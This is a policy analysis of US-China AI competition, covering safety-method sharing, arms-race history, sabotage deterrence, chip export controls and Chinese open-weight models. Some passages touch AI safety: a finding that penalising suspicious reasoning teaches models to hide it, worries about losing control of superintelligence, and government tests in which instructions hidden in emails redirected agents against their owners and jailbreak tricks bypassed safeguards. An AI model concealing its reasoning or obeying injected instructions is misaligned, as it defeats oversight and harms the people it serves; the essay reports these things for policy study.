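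The United States later reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway, finishing in 2014, while Russia deployed new missiles with several. Each country chose what suited the forces it already had. A ban on general AI agents would raise the same difficulty. It would most hurt the country whose companies depended most on such agents, and that country's government might see the safety argument as an excuse.

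Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that they did so because they saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard that agrees to restraint and accepts its position at least receives useful knowledge in return.

### Sharing AI safety methods

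Trager suggests that AI might have an equivalent of PALs, and mentions the need to stop people from turning commercial AI into weapons. But unlike a nuclear lock, many AI safety methods also make the AI more capable. The table summarises RAND's examples.

| What a state might share | How it helps with safety | What else a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model to give answers that people approve of | A model trained to follow whatever values its developer prefers, including Communist Party ideology |
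| Tests for dangerous abilities | Show whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example | Material for training a model to carry one out |
| Interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside | May provide evidence that a system is safe enough to use | Ideas for more efficient models, which help most where chips are scarce |
| Risk-management and incident-reporting procedures | Help organisations notice dangers and learn from failures | Little technical knowledge, though perhaps more confidence to deploy AI |

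RAND therefore considers the procedures in the last row a safer subject for cooperation with China than technical methods. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. But these procedures would do little to change which kind of AI a laboratory builds, because they don't make a controllable approach cheaper or more capable. A state that shared only what was completely safe to share would probably not steer its rival much.

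Some technical findings may be both useful and fairly safe to share, such as the warning that penalising suspicious-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide it. An American researcher can explain this in a sentence, and Chinese engineers can test it on a small model of their own. Like Soviet engineers who heard about PALs, they would not have to install anything made in America, so they would have less reason to fear a hidden switch. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest shared protocols and verification methods, which might be suitable if each side could use them without showing the other its most advanced models.

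More complex methods raise the same problem that stopped the United States from helping China with permissive action links (PALs). To teach a Chinese laboratory to monitor a frontier agent, an American company might have to show how its own agent works. It could demonstrate the method on an older model, but the method might then fail on newer ones. Sharing software instead of explanations would reveal less about the American system but give the Chinese laboratory more reason to suspect a trap.

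Secrecy may not protect a lead for long. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods themselves, but thinks that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI starts to progress much faster. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, uses the example of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that rivals would stay close behind even if AI laboratories had wartime levels of security. If he is right, a government gives up less by sharing a safety method than it might think.

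The worry that kept PALs from Pakistan, that added safety would encourage more risk-taking (risk compensation), is harder to answer. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might encourage Chinese organisations to drive faster. How much this matters depends on what the rival would have done without the help. Suppose a defence ministry has a 40% chance of deploying an autonomous system, and the system, if deployed, has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. The overall risk is 4%. A foreign government then shares a method that halves the chance of an accident to 5%. If the ministry's added confidence raises the chance of deployment to 90%, the overall risk rises to 4.5%.

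If the ministry was certain to deploy the system anyway, the same method would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. So a government should be more willing to share safety methods for systems its rival already uses than for systems the rival is holding back because it doesn't trust them. The government would need good intelligence to tell the two apart.

### Contacts between American and Chinese specialists

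In January 2025 RAND recommended that American officials start talking to Chinese AI safety specialists even without an ambitious project in mind, so that the two sides would know each other if cooperation became urgent. China did not then have an official national AI safety institute, but several Chinese institutions were doing similar work. Two months earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could agree to this without revealing any technology, though neither country could easily check whether the other was complying.

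Researchers made more detailed proposals. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document listed areas where competitors might benefit from working together, such as developing ways to verify claims about AI systems. In July Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Shanghai called for internationally agreed limits on dangerous AI behaviour, with compliance that outsiders could verify. These meetings may have built some trust, but they did not commit any government or company to change what it was developing.

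Nuclear specialists have had much longer to build such relationships. Stanford University ran joint projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on preventing nuclear terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that these projects drew on long-standing relationships between scientists in the two countries. In 2016 the American and Chinese governments jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. By 2026, competition between the two countries had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit (NTI (2026)). Experts still met at the centre in July 2026, but only for unofficial talks.

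## Escalation and arms-race risks

When governments put pressure on each other, contacts between their specialists tend to suffer, but the pressure can also do more serious harm. A rival that feels threatened may build faster, choose a worse weapon, or attack while it still can. American officials argued about these dangers throughout the Cold War, usually without knowing which Soviet weapons were responses to American ones.

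### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the late 1960s the United States planned Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect its missile silos. Opponents warned that the Soviet Union would respond with more warheads. In the 1970s the Soviets did deploy multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), which could have overwhelmed Safeguard. But by then the ABM Treaty of 1972 had restricted the system, and the United States finished only one site, which it shut down in 1976.

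The strategist Colin Gray (1982) argues in *Understanding the Arms Race* that the Soviets would have built these forces anyway, because they mainly wanted to be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. The timing does not settle whether he is right, because he also points out that a major weapon takes five to ten years or more to develop. The missiles the Soviets began deploying in 1974 came from decisions they had made when Safeguard still looked likely. As with the American MIRVs, fear of a missile defence may have helped start a programme that then continued without it.

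Gray found that the Soviets eventually adjusted their total spending to large changes in the American defence budget, and adapted their tactics and equipment to particular American weapons. But he found very little evidence that one side's major weapons programmes determined which major programmes the other side chose. This weakens the case for channeling, which depends on influencing those choices.

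One of Gray's examples is the MX, a large American missile. President Carter planned to hide 200 of them among 4,600 shelters. The programme was a response to the Soviet threat, but the number 200 was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator who did not want the force to look capable of a first strike. The CIA reportedly predicted that the Soviets might respond with well over 20,000 warheads. According to Gray, the agency based this figure largely on its own strategic reasoning, without Soviet evidence.

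Gray even doubted that "arms race" names a distinct process. He suspected that the term was mostly a metaphor for the ordinary war preparations of countries that expect to fight each other. Soviet military spending grew by roughly 4% a year under Brezhnev, whether American spending was rising or falling. But Gray was arguing against critics of the MX missile, and he admitted that there was almost no direct evidence about Soviet motives, so he had to rely on inference too. He was also too confident that Soviet thinking would not change, since Soviet leaders agreed five years later to destroy a whole class of missiles.

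### Weapons built after the ABM Treaty

When the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, it said it needed protection against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. It eventually placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a large Russian attack. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

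This explanation fits some of the weapons better than others. Sarmat, a heavy missile, was meant to replace ageing Soviet missiles built at a factory in Ukraine, so Russia would have needed something like it anyway. Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target, grew out of Soviet work in the 1980s on defeating the missile defences that Reagan proposed. Fear of missile defence better explains Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, because Russia's ordinary missiles could already reach the United States more cheaply.

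A small American missile defence may have backfired by helping lead Russia to develop Burevestnik, a missile that was possibly dangerous even to test. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian test site killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials linked the accident to the missile.

China had more reason than Russia to worry about a small defence, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. American intelligence reported in 2001 that China had been able for about twenty years to put several warheads on one missile, but the Pentagon first reported in 2015 that China had done so. China had apparently changed its mind, and missile defence is a plausible reason.

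American missile defence is a weaker explanation for how much China has built since then. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024, and in 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images. But the number of American interceptors had hardly changed in the preceding years. Meanwhile, China had become much richer, its leaders wanted armed forces equal to any in the world, and tension over Taiwan had grown. American missile defence probably influenced the kinds of weapons China and Russia built more than the number, much as American bombers seem to have influenced the type of Soviet air defence.

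### The 1983 war scare

Pressure can also lead a rival to expect an attack. In 1981 the KGB started a programme, RYaN, to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a nuclear first strike. Its officers in Western capitals had to report details such as the number of lights on in government offices at night. Some doubted that an attack was likely but still reported the signs Moscow had asked for, and their reports seemed to confirm Moscow's fears.

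American actions added to the fear. In the early 1980s US ships and aircraft operated provocatively close to Soviet territory. In 1983 President Reagan announced his missile defence project, and NATO prepared to place missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Two months later NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed procedures for using nuclear weapons. The KGB sent its foreign stations an urgent warning, and the Soviet air force readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland.

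People still disagree about how dangerous this was. US intelligence concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. The president's intelligence advisory board disagreed in a 1990 report, kept secret until 2015, and warned that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, also described real alarm in Moscow. But the historian Simon Miles, who used Eastern European archives, argues that there was no war scare. He finds that the exercise did not seriously alarm the Soviet bloc's intelligence services and that RYaN was still rudimentary.

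The readied aircraft show that some Soviet commanders took precautions, but not that they expected an attack. No known document shows that Soviet leaders considered launching one themselves. American officials learned most of this only afterwards, and even with much more information they disagreed about what it meant. A government that puts pressure on a rival cannot count on knowing at the time how frightened the rival is.

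### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have compared many disputes to test whether arms races make war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates, which was supposed to give a high result only when both sides were arming quickly. Disputes that followed an arms race became wars 82% of the time, compared with 4% for the others.

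Paul Diehl could not reproduce this result. Wallace had split the world wars into many separate cases, which supplied most of the wars in his data. His measure also multiplied the two countries' growth rates in spending, so it could count one country's build-up as a race. Growth of 40% in one country and 3% in its rival gives 120, while growth of 10% in both gives only 100. When Diehl corrected these problems, most of the difference disappeared.

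*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tested different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes to try to resolve the disagreement. Every combination showed a significant link between arms races and escalation, and removing the controversial world war cases made little difference. The table includes one of Diehl's tests and one of Sample's.

| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
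|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's test, 31 of the 257 disputes became wars. If arms races made no difference, the 53 disputes that followed one should have produced about 6.4 wars, but they produced 14. Chance alone would create a gap that large about three times in 10,000. In Diehl's test, the expected number was 1.8 and the actual number was 3. Chance would create that gap about 30% of the time, so Diehl's result is too weak to show a link or rule one out.

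These studies include only disputes that actually happened, so they miss any disputes that arms races deterred. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals have arms races, which deter 80 of them from any dispute. The other 20 pairs each have one dispute, and 5 of these become wars. Among another 100 pairs with no arms race, 80 have a dispute, and 8 of these become wars. Disputes after an arms race would look more dangerous, because 25% became wars instead of 10%, even though the pairs with arms races fought fewer wars.

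*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and that the result held in a model that analysed disputes and wars separately. This is good evidence against the idea that arms races usually keep the peace.

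It is weaker evidence that arms races cause war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that want the same territory may arm because they expect to fight over it, and then fight. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (Rider, 2013) found that arms races are most likely in conditions such as territorial rivalries. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) found that territorial disputes are also much more likely to escalate than other disputes. A territorial dispute could therefore cause both the arms race and the war.

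Sample nevertheless thinks that arming itself adds danger. In a 1998 article, she argues that leaders who believe in meeting strength with strength make different choices in a dispute when both sides are arming. In *Anticipating War?* (2016), she accepts that states often expect the wars they arm for, but considers this trivial when they are already in conflict over territory. The United States and China have such a conflict over Taiwan, so the findings on territorial rivals may be more relevant to them than averages for all countries. But no study of past rivals can show how much an AI race would add to the risk.

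Research on military spending in general is more reassuring. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found no sign that higher spending increases the risk of conflict in the next few years. A 12% increase was associated with a 2% lower risk ten years later, which would reduce the average chance of being in conflict from 26% to about 25.5%. They think their method overstates any danger from spending, because countries often spend more when they expect trouble.

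Their result does not contradict Sample's, because they mostly studied a single country's spending, while she studied two rivals arming together. Also, most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars. For pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct conflict. They found a lower risk when they also counted indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, but that analysis included only 61 conflicts. In autocracies, a 12% increase in spending was associated with a slightly higher risk of conflict.

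### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could make competition in AI safer. They reason that any state's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would threaten every other state, because the builders could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate their rivals. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, through cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, by attacking data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to seize a monopoly.

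They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which either side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They believe MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. They think it works because a large AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. Putting data centres deep underground would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or dishonest employees could still get in.

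To keep the threat of sabotage from starting a war, one proposal calls for governments to agree on which actions would count as more serious than others, build large data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify them. Governments would also have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a facility is following the rules.

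If the threat of attack worked, it would discourage bids for superintelligence and leave other AI work alone, which is close to channeling. But it would give a state little reason to make its most powerful systems more controllable, because if Hendrycks and his colleagues are right, rivals would attack a superintelligence whether or not it obeyed its owners. Developers might also try to train powerful systems with fewer chips and in places that are harder to find, even if those systems were harder to control.

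The comparison with nuclear weapons has other weaknesses. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before a project succeeded, when intelligence agencies might disagree about how close it was. In 1983 they disagreed about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack, and a rival's progress in AI could be just as hard to judge. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone. The victim of a cyberattack might also think it was the start of a war.

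*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites several researchers who doubt that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, since that state would have to reduce the harm from a nuclear response to an acceptable level. The paper also reports wide disagreement about whether states would start a war to stop a rival's AI project, with Hendrycks and his colleagues among those who think it most likely. If the sceptics are right, the threat of sabotage is less credible, but the race it is supposed to prevent is also less dangerous.

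### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. These are the usual reasons given for the United States to race to build it, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they are stronger reasons not to race.

A country that raced under these conditions would face three dangers. First, its rivals might attack before it finished. Tight secrecy would not prevent this, because rivals that could not keep up by stealing the technology would have more reason to use force. Second, the country might lose control of its own system. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, because rivals could copy or stop a gradual advance. A sudden improvement would leave little time to learn how to control the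 system. Third, the few people in charge of it could use it to take power at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table shows how much the United States values each outcome in their illustrative model. China's values mirror these.

| | China holds back | China races |
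|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The United States races | 2 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma. The United States does better by racing if China races, and by holding back if China holds back. With these values, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in three. If racing alone were worth 12, the United States would do better by racing whatever China did, so trust would not help. A government might believe it is in this last situation if it thinks its engineers can control superintelligence and its institutions would survive having it.

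Katzke and Futerman also show how cautious governments could end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, it would build. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Their case depends heavily on that difference, and other specialists doubt that civilian and military AI are easy to tell apart.

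Hendrycks and his colleagues expect the fear of a limited attack by a rival to keep the peace. That depends on every government correctly judging how far its rivals have got and how they would respond. Katzke and Futerman start from nearly the same beliefs but expect a different result. They think a rival might judge that it could keep a limited attack from growing into a nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly started direct military conflict.

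### Demonstrating restraint

Shortly after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that the United States should tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow. Patell and Guest propose that the United States give similar reassurance about AI by showing that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Researchers at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies have published similar but shorter proposals.

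A promise like this is hard to believe, because it would matter most after the United States had become powerful enough to break it. A new president could also have different aims, and gaining so much power could change the current president's. Spending money to show good intentions would not solve the problem. For example, a peaceful American government might value avoiding a war at 50, while an aggressive one might value it at 90 because it could dominate its rivals later. Both would pay for a gesture that costs 40, so a rival would learn nothing from it, and only the aggressive government would pay for one that costs 60.

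A better method would penalize the United States for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that it could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise. Even this might fail if dominating the world were worth more to the United States than any asset it could offer. They also suggest more modest steps, such as regular diplomacy, rules for military use of AI, and instructions for American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They do not expect any one of these measures to be enough.

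These steps might still help because a rival would be uncertain about much else. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that AI can give a country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then use this power to destroy China's independence. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 6%. If the officials would consider attacking only when the risk is above 5%, American reassurance that lowers the 40% estimate to 20% would reduce the overall risk to 3% and remove their reason to attack. But new restrictions on China's AI industry could push that estimate back up, so a government that tries to steer its rival through pressure could easily undermine its own reassurances.

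In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a rapid move to détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, though he sees little sign of an agreement. He thinks less competition between the two governments would also improve the behaviour of the leading American companies.

A state could offer the firmest reassurance by building AI that was unable to help it attack another country's independence, or that always refused to. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet build such a system reliably, and that a rival would struggle to confirm that the state had no secret system without these limits. The system would also have to pass its limits on to any AI it helped to create, in a form its owners could not remove. But the ability to correct an AI's goals is one of the main protections against accidents, so an AI that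 its own engineers could not change might reassure China about American intentions while being harder to control.

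## What chip controls and open models have done to AI investment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. These controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of steering, although American officials did not design them for that purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, military or civilian. A policy with that aim does not distinguish between systems that Chinese engineers can correct and systems that they can't. But it made compute scarcer for Chinese developers and left them to decide how to respond, so their decisions are some evidence of what a deliberate strategy might achieve.

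### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its H100 chip that it could legally sell to China because its links to other chips were slower. A year after the first rules, BIS restricted the H800 too and extended its licensing of chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 it blacklisted another 140 companies and institutions. The stated goal was to impair China's ability to make the most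 advanced chips itself, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

American policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes. In April 2025 the government had blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but it reversed that decision in July. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that from January 2026 officials would review each application individually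 instead of presuming that it should be denied. Very few H200s reached China before Nvidia gave up on selling them there.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of speed. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same rating. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions, and did not mention the safety of Chinese AI.

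Gupta and Reddie blame the reversals on the failure to agree on what harm the controls should prevent. Without a definition, officials had no standard for refusing a sale, and the argument became a negotiation over business interests. A government trying to steer a rival would have the same trouble if it couldn't say which systems it wanted the rival to avoid. The reversals also make the controls a poor signal. A Chinese laboratory planning two years ahead could not predict the price of compute, but it could conclude that relying on American suppliers was risky whatever kind of AI it built.

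### How Chinese developers adapted

DeepSeek's technical papers help separate the effects of the controls from choices the company would probably have made anyway. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of compute, which every developer wants because it makes models cheaper. Google researchers had built such models before the controls, and the French company Mistral, which can buy any chip, released one in 2023.

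Some of DeepSeek's other choices were responses to the restricted chip. Its engineers explained in a 2025 paper that data moved between neighbouring H800s less than half as fast as between the unrestricted chips, so they avoided a common way of splitting a model across chips and limited how many machines each token's data had to visit. These choices changed how the company ran its chips more than what kind of AI it built.

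DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. That fits Marshall's assumption of a limited budget, except that the limit is on chips rather than money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

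China's effort to make its own chips also began before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, and the United States blacklisted Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2019. The controls gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but its chips did not always meet their needs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

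Companies that could not buy enough chips also looked for compute owned by others. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also said that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model partly by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, in this case a model from the American company Anthropic. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and Kratsios did not say how he knew.

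Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) provides broader evidence that distillation is common. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Developers elsewhere use distillation too, so the chip controls did not create it, but they made it more valuable to Chinese developers because each answer from an American model reflects training that they did not have to use their own chips for.

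Chinese companies would probably have published their models' weights even without chip controls. Alibaba began doing so in August 2023, after Meta had shown that an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) could attract developers worldwide. Liang described openness as part of his company's culture and a way to win respect. But a chip shortage adds a practical reason to publish weights, because a laboratory that can't serve all its customers can let them run the model themselves.

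Beijing has also pushed industries to use AI, after a decade of campaigns for automated factories. Some Americans recommend the same approach. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the countries that spread AI through their economies will gain more than the one with the best model. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 explicitly encourages agents, not only the narrow systems one might hope factories would mostly want. It calls for the use of agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027.

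### The remaining gap

The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

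The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Alexander Barry measured it for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open-weight models in both comparisons came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| What was compared | Best open-weight model | Time behind the best public closed model |
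|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Several | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

More recent tests suggest that Moonshot has since done better than Z.ai. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and American companies may have more of those.

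A three-month gap does not show what the controls achieved. Without them, China might have caught up or even moved ahead, or its companies might have put less effort into efficiency.

There is some direct evidence of delay. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They might be exaggerating to discourage the restrictions, but the forecast is plausible for a company that depends on rented chips. If a laboratory's models are always two months behind at release, and the gap grows by a month every month until the next release, the laboratory is five months behind on average when it releases every six months and eight months behind when it releases every twelve.

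The same article reports that Z.ai has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model further. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5 and, the company says, performs as well as much larger ones. So far, the pressure has led Z.ai to release a smaller system of the same kind.

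### Whether Chinese AI became more controllable

There is no sign that the chip controls moved much Chinese investment toward predictors, formal guarantees or any other approach designed for control. But there is also little sign yet of the worst response in the surcharge example, a shift to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

Despite a shortage of chips, DeepSeek accepted a small safety-performance tradeoff in developing R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, though it did so for the sake of its users. An early version trained by reinforcement learning alone mixed languages, and its written steps were hard to follow. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language. Its paper reports that this slightly reduced performance, but that people preferred the readable version.

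Distillation may be making the reasoning of American models harder for outsiders to see. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full written steps from users and gave competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors can train their own models on those steps, so as distillation improves, companies have more reason to hide them. Customers and independent researchers then can't read the full steps, though the company still can.

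Government tests of Chinese models have mostly found weak safeguards. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. As an American agency, CAISI has an obvious interest in the result, but British testers have seen similar weaknesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 together, the model helped them write exploits and carry out cyberattacks without objecting.

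These tests mainly measure whether a model refuses to help with harmful work, not whether people can control it. A model that does whatever its user asks may be very easy to control but very dangerous if the user intends harm. The 2025 evaluation also included a more relevant test, which measured whether a stranger could redirect an AI agent against its owner's wishes. Testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent had to read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them. But the tests can't show that chip controls caused this weakness, because nobody ran them on comparable Chinese models before October 2022.

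Publishing a model's weights also reduces control over it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall or correct copies that people have already downloaded. In this respect, the Chinese preference for open models moves away from systems that people can limit and shut down. But it also helps anyone trying to steer China, because a foreign government can study an open model's weights and run any test it likes, which it can't do with a closed model. Outsiders can therefore see much more of what Moonshot and Z.ai have built than a Chinese analyst can see of an American company's work.

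China has adopted AI safety rules of its own, for reasons unrelated to chips. Since August 2023, ten months after the first chip controls, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must register their models with the government. The government was mainly worried about what chatbots might tell people. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to improving AI ethics rules, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision. The same article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, so it is unlikely to slow AI development. It gives officials a legal basis for demanding more controllable systems, but it doesn't require companies to build them.

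### What cheap open models do to American companies

Chinese open models also put price pressure on American AI companies. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 55 on an independent index, against 58 for Opus. Moonshot has published the weights, so other companies can also run the model and compete to sell it for less. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi, so American companies would face price pressure even if China had no AI industry.

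Open models also shorten the time in which a company can charge extra for having the best model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which discusses the threat to American companies' profit margins, finds that in December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and earns an extra $200 million a month until an open model catches up. The company makes $400 million if that takes seven months but loses $200 million if it takes four.

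This could make caution more expensive. If the company delays its release by a month for safety testing and the Chinese laboratory still catches up on the same date, the company loses $200 million. That is a seventh of its extra income from a seven-month lead, but a quarter of its extra income from a four-month lead. But if the laboratory catches up by distilling the company's model, it can't start until the model is on sale, so the delay holds up both of them and costs the company much less. Distillation, which American companies regard as theft, may therefore weaken one of their reasons for rushing.

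It is unclear whether any of this has reduced American spending on safety, because the leading companies do not publish safety budgets that outsiders can compare, and the race models make conflicting predictions about what poorer firms would do. Spending could plausibly rise or fall. A closed company can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse its model, which nobody can do with downloaded weights, so it might advertise safety as something a cheap competitor lacks. The companies have clearly put effort into blocking distillation, but that protects their business more than it makes their systems controllable.

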